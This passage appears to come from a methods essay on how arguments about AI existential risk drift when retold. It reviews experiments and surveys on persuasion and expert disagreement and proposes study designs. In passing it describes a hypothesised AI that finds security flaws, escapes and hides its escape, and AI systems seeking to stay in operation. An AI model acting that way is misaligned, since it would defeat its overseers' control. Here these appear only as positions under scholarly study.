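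If people forget an argument's premises when they retell it, that is not evidence against its conclusion, whether the conclusion is "AI could take over" or "people will keep control".

### Testing what readers believe

To find out whether a change in wording affects beliefs, researchers have to assign readers to versions at random. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* did this with published stories that contained spin and versions rewritten without it. In each trial, 150 patients or caregivers read a story with spin and 150 read one without. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the stories with spin rated the treatment as more likely to help patients. Expertise may offer little protection against spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes a similar trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts, and spin raised their ratings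 of the treatment by 0.71 points on average.

A study of AI arguments can replace the two versions with a source text and a retelling from the end of a chain. It also needs a third group that reads a neutral text, so that researchers can tell whether the source text persuades anyone. Researchers should draw the retellings at random from many chains. The figures below are invented averages for the question "How likely is it, in percent, that humanity will lose control of the future to AI?"

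| Argument | Neutral text | Source text | Late retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20 | 26 | 23 |
| Skeptical | 20 | 14 | 17 |

Both arguments lose half their effect. Compared with the source text, the late retelling leaves readers of the risk argument less worried and readers of the skeptical argument more worried. As with net strengthening, the two differences cancel out unless the researcher reverses the sign for one side.

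The largest experiments on AI risk messages so far compared different messages rather than versions of one message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) assigned 10,800 people across three experiments to read headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read none. In two of the experiments, the existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall.

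Unlike a comparison of wordings, that result bears directly on the Distraction Argument, but it does not settle whether the argument is correct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of existential risk could still affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts without changing what individual readers worry about.

Studies without a control group are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that part of the increase could come from social pressure, and there was no second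 audience for comparison.

The survey suggests that familiarity with the subject affects how people respond. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A study of retellings should record how familiar readers are with the argument, because a result from newcomers may not hold for specialists.

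### A warning from a small poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows that a test of beliefs can easily mislead. Over four rounds, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

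One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it third most compelling. All eleven average ratings fell between 2 and 3, so they barely separated real arguments from an irrelevant one. Some respondents may have meant by their ratings that the text made a good case about music. A better question would name the conclusion: "How strongly does this text support the claim that AI threatens humanity?"

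Changes in people's estimates were a little more informative, since the music argument ranked third from last at raising them. But the changes depended heavily on whether people also saw counterarguments. When the arguments came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main round of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. People were not randomly assigned to the two rounds, so something else may have contributed to the difference. Still, dropping one objection from a retelling could affect readers more than dropping two premises.

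The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It mentioned 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts give to extinction, while the median estimate in the poll was 11 percent. Many readers may have moved towards the experts' figure. If so, a retelling that left out the number could make people more worried even though it contained less information.

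AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking, so its individual figures deserve little weight, but it is more useful for planning studies. In the main round, the real arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference that small between two groups with 80 percent power takes about 5,800 people per group. The difference in effect between a source text and its retelling would probably be even smaller. Asking each person for an estimate before and after reading the text would reduce the number of people needed, but people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. In the main round, 65 percent gave the same answer twice.

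### Where experts disagree

Experts also learn many arguments from summaries, talks and colleagues. If retelling changes those arguments, two experts could disagree because they have different versions in mind.

*Why They Disagree* provides a starting map of the disagreements. It pairs each of the podcast's optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. Language models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82 percent of these pairs, compared with 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on relationships.

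The models then identified the premises on which each pair of arguments differed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. For existential risk, the root disagreements had the following average composition.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
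| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Optimists and pessimists about AI mostly disagree about what will happen and why. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

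These shares matter for a retelling study because speakers leave about a third of their causal premises unstated. Listeners are therefore likely to have to guess some of the premises that most often divide the two sides. Reporting the shares with decimals overstates their certainty, because the doctoral students checked how the models extracted arguments but not how the models compared those arguments.

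### Are experts answering the same argument?

Some of the podcast guests describe the other side's argument before rejecting it. LeCun says that "AI doomers" expect superintelligence to arrive as a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Yampolskiy's argument, as *Why They Disagree* reconstructs it, includes no such event. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that no one can guarantee their safety forever. Andreessen's objection is about an AI that a software bug can derail. In the argument paired with his, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a system that finds security flaws, escapes and hides its escape.

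Other people may well hold the views that LeCun and Andreessen reject, so these examples don't prove that either man misrepresents his opponents. They do suggest a test:

1. Ask each expert to write out the opposing argument from memory.
2. Score it against a text that several opponents have endorsed, using the same unit codes as in the chains.
3. Have a random half of the experts read the endorsed text. The others read a neutral text of the same length.
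4. Ask everyone which premises of the opposing argument they reject, and how likely they think its conclusion is.

If experts add premises in step 1, object to those premises, and disagree less after reading the endorsed text, they were partly responding to a different argument. If they remember the argument accurately, or if reading the text doesn't change how much they disagree, the disagreement probably has another cause.

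Unfamiliarity with the other side's terms is weaker evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence". It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Unfamiliarity may cause skepticism, as Field suggests, or people who are already worried may read more about AI safety.

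Field's survey also contains a small case of drift. According to the abstract, only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. A journalist who copied the abstract accurately would repeat this mistake.

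Field also randomly assigned the experts to read one of four articles, three warning about technology and one serving as a baseline. None of the articles had a clear effect on their views. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews, but only 87 people continued past the reading. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of around 0.85 standard deviations or more.

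### What happens when both sides understand each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more thorough test in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. In regular video calls, participants had to summarize each other's views.

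At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, which had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

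Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, the concerned group gave much the same skeptical arguments as the skeptics did. Both lists included the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical.

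The match was not perfect, because the skeptics also argued that 2100 is too soon, a point missing from the concerned group's list of skeptical arguments. The skeptics also often credited the concerned group with arguing that people should be cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, an argument the concerned group itself seldom made. Someone who leaves a point out of a top three may still have understood it, but blinded coders could score paired lists like these.

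The two groups disagreed most about timing and about what counts as evidence. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This fits the finding in *Why They Disagree* that forecasts and causal claims divide the two sides.

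The project shows that well-informed people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree enormously. It is weaker evidence about the wider debate, because the researchers chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and communicated well. The researchers also judged the quality of the summaries themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some participants volunteered that it had not.

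Firm disagreement is also common after such projects in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said there was no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### When agreement counts as independent evidence

Drift research also bears on how much weight expert agreement deserves. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied the wording, so the shared wording doesn't show whether the signatories reached their views separately.

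How strongly expert agreement supports a claim depends on whether each expert would have withheld support if the claim were false. Suppose an expert who examines a claim endorses it 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. An endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. An expert who repeats whatever a trusted colleague says adds no evidence beyond the colleague's endorsement. If ten experts endorse the claim after examining entirely separate evidence, the odds are multiplied by $2^{10} = 1024$, but if nine of them are only repeating the first, the odds just double. Most real groups fall between these cases, because experts who think for themselves may still have read the same few papers and inherited the same mistakes.

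Shared wording is a reason to give experts' agreement less weight when it indicates that they copied the judgment itself. A shared error, such as two experts attributing the same invented date to the same book, is a strong sign of this. Another is a string of experts who cite one another but give no evidence of their own. Agreement should not lose weight when experts use a standard definition, sign a joint text after reaching their own view, or support the same sentence with different evidence. Experts who use different wording may still not have reached their opinions independently, since people can paraphrase a borrowed opinion.

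Figures need the same scrutiny. According to Kestin and Soares, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question gave a median 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If ten newspaper columns quote that median, they all repeat one survey result. The 1,321 answers are better evidence than the columns, although many of the researchers may have heard the same arguments.

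Forecasts on both sides may not be independent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best predictors of whether participants expected to change their minds was whether their peers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes eleven similar forecasts from either group weaker evidence than eleven independent ones. Researchers can ask experts when they first held a view, what evidence persuaded them, and whether they would keep it if a particular person or paper turned out to be wrong.

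### Reporting the findings fairly

Partisans could misuse almost any result. If risk arguments lose their qualifiers when retold, a skeptic might say that fear of AI comes from distorted retellings. If skeptical arguments lose more premises, someone worried about AI might say that skeptics have no real arguments. Both would be treating changes in an argument's wording as evidence about whether its conclusion is true. Either side could also cite only the one chain of retellings that makes its opponents look foolish.

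Campaigners might use the same methods to find the version of a message that spreads best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to learn what mobilizes the public. That is a legitimate aim, but a message could do well in such a test because it leaves out a qualifier. Researchers who publish the most persuasive retellings should include the fidelity score of each one.

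A research team can guard against its own bias by drafting its conclusions before it has any data. It writes one paragraph for the case where risk arguments lose more in retelling and another for the case where skeptical arguments do. The two paragraphs should differ only in the names of the sides. If the team has called the loss "distortion" in one and "simplification" in the other, it should revise the wording. The team should then ask one worried reader and one skeptical reader to check the final report, and publish every chain of retellings along with the results for each text.

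Other people will retell the report too. The spin in medical news usually began in the papers' abstracts, so the report's main limitation belongs in the same sentence as its main finding, where journalists are less likely to drop it. For example, the report could say, "After five retellings, 30 risk arguments kept 48 percent of their content and 30 skeptical arguments kept 41 percent, which does not show that either side is right."
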